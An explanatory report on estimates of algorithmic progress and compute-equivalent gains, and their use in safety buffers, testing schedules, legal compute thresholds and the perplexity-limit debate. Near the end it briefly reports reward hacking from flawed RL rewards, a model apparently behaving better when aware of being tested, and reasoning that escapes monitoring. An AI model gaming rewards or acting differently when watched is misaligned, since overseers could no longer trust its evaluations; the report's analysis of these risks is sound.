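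The highest of the well-known rates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The rate measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls with later models.

| Source | Gain per year | What it holds fixed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | Text-prediction loss | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
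| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Score on a capability index | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 | Level on a different capability index | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Text-prediction loss, relative to LSTMs | 1.8 to 2.6, from the first sensitivity test above |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Score on ten fairly easy tests, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The ranges in the last two rows are narrow because they reflect only some of the uncertainty within one experimental setup, while the wider ranges also include differences between real models. The estimates with the narrowest ranges are therefore not necessarily the best.

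### The 60-fold estimate

For a given level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MIRI finds each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. Across the different levels, the weighted average of these rates is a gain of about 60× a year, and the median is 16×.

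The slopes of the lines range from about 2 a year to 30,000 a year. The steepest line is for a level that Grok 3 reached using a great deal of compute, about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less. Leaving out that level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is more trustworthy.

Critics object that newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks, or to have seen the questions. The analysis's author accepts that this inflates the result, but there is no good estimate of how much.

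Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The author replies that reasoning training is a real algorithmic improvement, and that inference is usually cheap compared with what a dangerous user could afford. That is a fair answer about who could reach a capability at all, but a poor one about how much total computation a task now takes.

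A more technical objection is that some of the starting models were inefficient. Their developers may have used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make it easy for the next model to look like a breakthrough. Removing two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. These models therefore explain some of the result, but not most of it.

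Errors in the compute figures may be more serious. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so a model whose compute is underestimated is especially likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200 a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. The author corrected the ones that stood out, but smaller errors of the same kind would still push the rate up.

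Finally, a small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, and the calculation leaves out the larger model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Leaving it out is fine for a catch-up rate, because later developers can learn from existing models. But we can't use that rate to estimate how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, since they have no better model to learn from.

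Even with all these corrections, the catch-up rate for 2023 to 2025 was probably well above 3 a year. As a rough figure for how quickly others can reproduce a capability, 10 or 20 is reasonable, but 60 is too high.

### When better developers choose different training runs

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another problem with estimates from published models. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but some are ahead, and the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

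In a simplified version with data only, the loss *L* follows

ln *L* = constant − *β* × ln *D* − *β*_year × *years* − *β* × *ε*

where *D* is the amount of training text and *ε* is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The annual rate of progress is *β*_year / *β*. Nobody can observe *ε*, so the estimate leaves it out.

If developers with better methods use less data, because they can produce a leading model without it, then models trained on a lot of text will tend to be built with worse methods, and extra text will look less useful than it is. The estimated *β* will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. If developers with better methods also have more data, perhaps because both come from having good engineers, the bias goes the other way.

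Whitfill simulated this with a true rate of 45% a year. With a correlation of −0.5 between methods and data, the estimated rate was 93%, and with a correlation of +0.5 it was 16.5%. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but a moderate correlation can double the estimated rate or cut it by almost two-thirds.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed put *β* at about 0.37, while the 2024 estimate has about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference would make the logarithmic rate nine times too high, and dividing that rate by nine would reduce a gain of 2.8× a year to about 1.12×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons, such as model size. Adopting 1.12× as a correction would be a mistake, but the objection means that 2.8× could be far off.

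More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because developers' compute would still be correlated with the quality of their methods. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign methods and compute independently, or finding cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

### Newer rates from 2026

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind, training every model themselves so that the results couldn't be skewed by better developers choosing different amounts of compute. They found a gain of 1.57 a year from data and model designs together, 1.51 from data alone and 1.24 from model designs alone. They give several reasons why the joint gain is below the older figure of about 3. Some improvements may help only at larger scales, and the experiment left out tokenizers, synthetic data and data written by experts. Their tests were also mostly easy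 multiple-choice questions, and different data might have helped more on coding tests.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers a rough check using nanochat, a small training project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, running the hardware more efficiently for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, by a combined factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year, which is close to Patel and Han's result. Because the split is a guess, the agreement is weak evidence.

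Epoch AI's review gives a much higher best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The main difference is that Epoch's estimate includes post-training. It also relies partly on personal judgment, because there is little public data on how much compute developers spend on post-training. Both estimates could be right, since 1.57 is the rate for pre-training small models and 10 is the rate for everything developers do.

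### What can be averaged, multiplied or compared

Averaging makes sense for estimates of the same quantity, such as two teams' estimates of the gain from one optimizer at one model size. The estimates should have the same reference algorithm, performance measure, period and scale, and should differ mainly in their errors. The rates of 2.8, 6 and 60 shouldn't be averaged, because the result wouldn't describe any particular kind of progress. Any averaging should use the geometric mean.

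Multiplying compute-equivalent gains is safest when each gain comes from adding one technique to a model that already has the previous ones. The gains also have to apply at the scale in question. If a combination matters for a decision, testing the whole combination once is usually better than multiplying the gains of its parts.

Factors can only be multiplied together if they don't count the same gains. A forecaster could multiply a pre-training rate from before 2024 by a one-time gain of about 10 for early reasoning models to get a rough estimate of their combined effect. But multiplying MIRI's rate by the same 10 would count the gain from reasoning twice, since many of the later models in that analysis are already reasoning models. Treating the 10 as an annual rate would also be a mistake, because there is no reason to expect another gain of that size every year.

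Engineering work can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a hypothetical company that uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but an outsider who assumes 60% throughout has already included it in the growth of compute.

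Comparing estimates requires the same conditions as averaging them, except that a comparison can vary one condition on purpose, for example to see how a gain changes with scale. Similar numbers are not enough to show that two estimates agree. The same post points out that three well-known annual factors of roughly 3 or 4 describe different things: training compute for a given loss, a company leader's estimate of all efficiency improvements, and the price of running a model.

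### Whether many noisy estimates are informative together

Davidson and colleagues defend their noisy CEGs as informative in aggregate. We can test this by writing each estimate as

log(estimate) = log(true gain) + shared bias + individual error

Suppose the individual errors are independent and typically make an estimate 3 times too high or too low. Averaging the survey's 13 estimates shrinks this error to a factor of about 3^(1/√13), or 1.4. With 100 estimates it would be about 1.1. But if every estimate is also 3 times too high for some common reason, the average will be 3 times too high however many estimates it includes. A larger collection is then more misleading, because its narrower range makes the wrong answer look more certain.

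The survey's estimates seem to share biases that raise the CEG, including selective publication, weak baselines and undertrained larger models. Their individual errors also aren't fully independent, because several estimates rely on the same GPT-3 or PaLM models. If one of those models was unusually weak, several CEGs are too high.

Davidson and colleagues reply that researchers can identify the most misleading cases by experiment and correct or exclude them. Researchers can do this for a benchmark on which extra training barely helps, because they can see the flat curve, but they can't do it for comparisons that nobody published.

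The defense therefore supports a modest claim. Even if typical gains of 10 are really 3, cheap enhancements still help as much as tripling training compute. But the defense doesn't support the survey's stronger conclusion that enhancements are typically worth one or two orders of magnitude of pre-training compute.

Epoch AI argues that different approaches all find several-fold progress each year, and that this is probably no coincidence. But most of those approaches rely on published models, uncertain compute figures and the assumption that gains don't depend on scale, so they could easily all be wrong together. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han avoid some of these problems, and they give annual factors of about 2.1 and 1.57 respectively. They are also biased, mostly because they leave things out. Agreement between methods that are likely to err in opposite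 directions would be much stronger evidence than another estimate from the same database.

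## Using an estimate in a safety decision

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) estimate of "somewhere between 5 and 20" can be precise enough for forecasting, but it is often too imprecise for deciding whether a model needs new safety tests or whether a law should cover it. Those decisions are yes or no, and the answer may be different at 5 than at 20.

### How large a safety buffer should be

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers start precautions below the capability level thought dangerous. Developers are meant to use the CEG to decide how far below.

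A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer believes that models without enhancements become dangerous at about 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to know whether enhancements could make this model equally dangerous. A gain of 5 would be just enough, but the range of the survey's estimates covers gains of 1.4 and 20 as well as 5.

| CEG | Effective compute of the model | Training compute at which precautions should start | Result for this model |
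|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | Well below the line, no precautions |
| 5 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Exactly on the line |
| 20 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Four times over the line |

So the published range allows every possible decision about this model.

The range also greatly affects who has to take precautions, and when. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $7 million, using an optimistic rental price for chips. At that price, precautions would start with runs that cost about $50 million if the buffer were 1.4, and $3.5 million if it were 20. Heim and Koessler also report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A developer whose runs grew at that pace would start precautions 3 months before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP with a buffer of 1.4, 14 months before with a buffer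 of 5, and 26 months before with a buffer of 20.

None of the three gains is quite the number the developer needs. The survey's figures mostly describe single techniques from 2023 or earlier, on ordinary benchmarks. A buffer has to cover the best combination of techniques that anyone is likely to apply before the developer next tests the model, including their effect on dangerous tasks. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the buffer may need to cover a few months of progress, because the developer can test again and withdraw the model if necessary. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the buffer for an open model would have to cover whatever people invent for as long as they use it. Davidson and colleagues expected enhancements to keep improving, which would make a buffer based on today's techniques too small for an open model. The same buffer might be too large for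 a model that its developer has already fine-tuned well, if METR is right that further gains are then hard to get.

Many developers would define danger by a test score instead of by FLOP. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds *m* points to the test, a CEG converts into a buffer like this:

buffer in points = *m* × log₁₀(CEG)

If a score of 60 on a hacking test would be dangerous and *m* is 20, precautions should start at a score of 57 for a CEG of 1.4, 46 for a CEG of 5 and 34 for a CEG of 20.

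If someone measured the enhancement on the same hacking test that sets the danger level, the developer already knows the gain in points, and converting it into compute and back can only add errors. The conversion is useful when the gain and the danger level come from different tests, or when the danger level is in FLOP. In both cases, the developer has to assume that the gain carries over beyond the test where it was measured.

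### When to test again

Three companies used effective compute in their first safety frameworks to decide when a model needed new tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after a twofold increase, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for them after a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 would therefore have met the threshold for new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind.

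All three companies have since revised these documents. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but applied it to automated tests in the domains that matter for risk, which is an improvement on a single general scale.

A trigger like this needs a less accurate estimate than a buffer does, at least while training compute is growing quickly. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. If better methods multiply effective compute by a further 1.57 a year, which is Patel and Han's estimate for small models, effective compute rises fourfold in about 9 months. If they multiply it by a further 10 a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for everything developers do, it rises fourfold in about four and a half months. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than six, but the time between tests differs only by a factor of two.

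If training compute stops growing, the testing schedule depends entirely on the disputed rate. A fourfold increase in effective compute would then take 7 months at the higher rate and about three years at the lower one. A company that believed the lower rate could go that long without testing.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind guarded against this in their first frameworks by adding a second trigger, which called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning (and, in Anthropic's case, tools). This schedule doesn't depend on any estimate. It leads to a few unnecessary tests, which seems a small drawback.

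### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶ FLOP.

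These laws count the operations used to train a model, regardless of how much they improve its performance. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, as well as pre-training. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer of the invented model fine-tunes it with 1% of its original compute and gets a CEG of 20. Its total under these laws rises from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model was already above the European threshold and stays below the Californian one, even though it now performs like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not fine-tuned this way.

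The rules for companies that modify someone else's model have the same gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that threshold is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute would use only 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

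Heim and Koessler would go further and count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding the rest. They also note that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the most they knew of for a language model was about 14%. Finally, they think measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden, especially since outside developers make many of them. The argument from size is weaker now because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, but the argument about burden still holds.

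They propose allowing for enhancements when choosing the threshold, and applying them when testing what a model can do. A CEG can help with choosing the threshold. If legislators worry about unenhanced models above 10²⁶ FLOP and expect enhancements worth a factor of 10, they should set the threshold at 10²⁵. The estimate then influences one decision, made in advance and in public, and a company can still count operations to find out whether the law covers it.

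Writing effective compute into the law would work badly. Heim and Koessler agree that it tracks risk better than raw compute does, but they say it is much harder to measure. A company has to know its duties before it starts an expensive training run, and at that point nobody has measured the gain from techniques it hasn't yet applied. Even after the gain is measured, two honest estimates can differ by a factor of five, which would lead to lawsuits.

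Anthropic gave a strong reason to doubt the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold on December 4, 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies don't often ask for rules that mainly burden themselves.

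In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread about what the news means for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about three times the compute. If so, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year ago would now take 10²⁶. Even a gain this modest is enough to bring a model from well above a legal compute threshold down to it.

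A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Heim and Koessler note that as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. They would raise the threshold if models above it turn out to be fairly harmless. So a CEG estimate gives legislators one reason to move a threshold, which they have to weigh against others.

### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different single scale, perplexity. It is another way of expressing pre-training loss, so limiting one limits the other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

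Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit. Each drawback applies at least partly to a scale based on compute.

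Loss leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan shows this with OpenAI's losses and with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), another Chinese report, gives the details.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
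| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

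A limit on pre-training compute would also miss the gain from post-training. A limit on effective compute wouldn't, provided that the estimate includes that gain. GPT-4.5 is the larger plain model in this table, and o1 outscores it. If we treat these models as one family, the CEG of o1 over GPT-4o must be greater than the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. But nobody could have known this until OpenAI had trained and tested o1. Loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and 机器之心 lists this among Pachocki's reasons for choosing it.

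In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from the base model's perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore slow progress by at most half (with a 95% interval from a quarter to two-thirds), though that would still be a large effect. Ivanov isn't sure that this result transfers to closed models, or to a world with a limit, where developers would put much more effort into post-training.

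The rate at which loss converts into capability also seems to change over time. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that capability measures didn't speed up to match. This makes a CEG measured on text prediction less reliable as a forecast of what models can do.

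Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not hurt the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Faking a low score on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

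Raw training compute is hard to fake. Cutting it usually makes the model worse, and Heim and Koessler note that the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing the model. Effective compute is easier to fake because it multiplies raw compute by the CEG, which a developer can easily manipulate. A developer who wanted a low CEG could put little effort into eliciting the enhanced model, tune the baseline carefully, or choose tests on which the technique helps little. Most errors in published CEGs now make the estimates too high, but if a high CEG brought new legal duties, errors would probably start to make them too low.

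Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, 机器之心 reports an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for the test. More pre-training also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

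Any limit on one input encourages developers to use more of the others. Under a limit on training compute, they would have more reason to improve their algorithms and have models reason for longer. Limiting effective compute instead would push them toward whatever the CEG leaves out, above all inference compute.

These objections count most against a limit on loss alone, which isn't quite what OpenAI proposed. In Kaplan's own summary of the plan, developers would base limits on "loss and other measurements". According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan's alternative combines a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

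### What an error costs in each direction

A weak baseline exaggerates the CEG and so enlarges the buffer. Whether the larger buffer is wrong depends on how the developer ran the safety test. In the earlier invented example, the enhanced model scored 60. The base model scored 30 with default settings, which gave a CEG of 1,000, and 45 with careful prompting, which gave a CEG of 32.

If the developer's safety test also used default settings, users could gain 30 points over its result, and a buffer of 1,000 is right for that test. If the test used careful prompting, a developer who applies the same buffer counts the benefit of good prompts twice. The CEG and the safety test therefore need the same starting point, which will rarely be the case when the CEG comes from someone else's paper.

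Poor elicitation of the enhanced model shrinks the buffer. If the enhanced model scored 50 points instead of 60 because of careless testing, its gain over the well-prompted base model would be 5 points and the CEG would be about 3 instead of 32. Too small a token budget also shrinks the buffer. This error is more dangerous because it makes a model look safe, and a developer who wants to release the model has little reason to look for it.

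Averages can hide a large gain in a dangerous domain. The tool with a CEG of 20 on 4 benchmarks has an average of only about 1.35 over all 40. Suppose those 4 benchmarks all test hacking. For the model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the average, far below the line, but 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the hacking tests alone, far above it, so the top and bottom rows of the first table could describe the same tool.

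How cautious to be depends on how bad each mistake would be and how large the error is likely to be. Suppose that about two-thirds of CEG estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the truth, with errors equally likely in both directions, and that the developer's best estimate is 2.5. The true gain then has about a 26% chance of exceeding 5, which would be enough for the model to reach the dangerous level. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as taking needless precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 11. So the developer should take them, even though its best estimate is half the gain needed to reach the dangerous level.

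Under the same assumptions, precautions are worthwhile for any best estimate above about 1.2. If better experiments reduced the typical error to a factor of 1.5, the cutoff would rise to 2.9. With better measurements, developers can therefore avoid many precautions even if the best estimate stays the same.

If the precaution does as much harm as the mistake it prevents, the cutoff is 5. The same estimate can thus justify an extra round of tests without justifying withholding the model. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend that lawmakers use crude measures for light requirements that regulators can later lift, and better measures for burdensome, lasting ones.

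It is better to correct an exaggerated CEG and then add a deliberate safety margin than to rely on the exaggeration as the margin. An exaggerated CEG errs on the safe side, but nobody knows by how much, and it may add no margin in the domain that matters.

### Direct tests and rough plans

A direct test of the dangerous capability is much better evidence than a CEG for deciding whether to release a model. Heim and Koessler use compute only as a first filter and leave the choice of safety measures mainly to evaluations and risk assessments. They want evaluators to fine-tune the model and apply other enhancements before testing it, then repeat the tests periodically. A direct test needs no scaling curve or reference algorithm, and it works even for an agent without a CEG.

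Nobody can test a model directly before training it, and no test covers techniques that people haven't invented yet. But a developer must decide months in advance how much security to build and how many evaluators to hire, and a rough CEG is useful for that. If the plausible gains run from 3 to 10, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should prepare for a model that performs like a plain one trained with about 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error of a factor of two would change the budget somewhat, and the developer can revise the plan once the model exists.

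Evaluators can also use a rough CEG to decide which enhancements to test first. An evaluator with time for three scaffolds should probably choose those with the largest gains on related tasks, even if the exact figures are unreliable.

The developer of the model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should test it directly rather than keep debating whether the gain is 1.4, 5 or 20. The developer should give the model the best tools and scaffold available, allow it a large token budget and run the hacking tests. If the model clearly fails them, the buffer only has to cover techniques that appear before the next round of tests.
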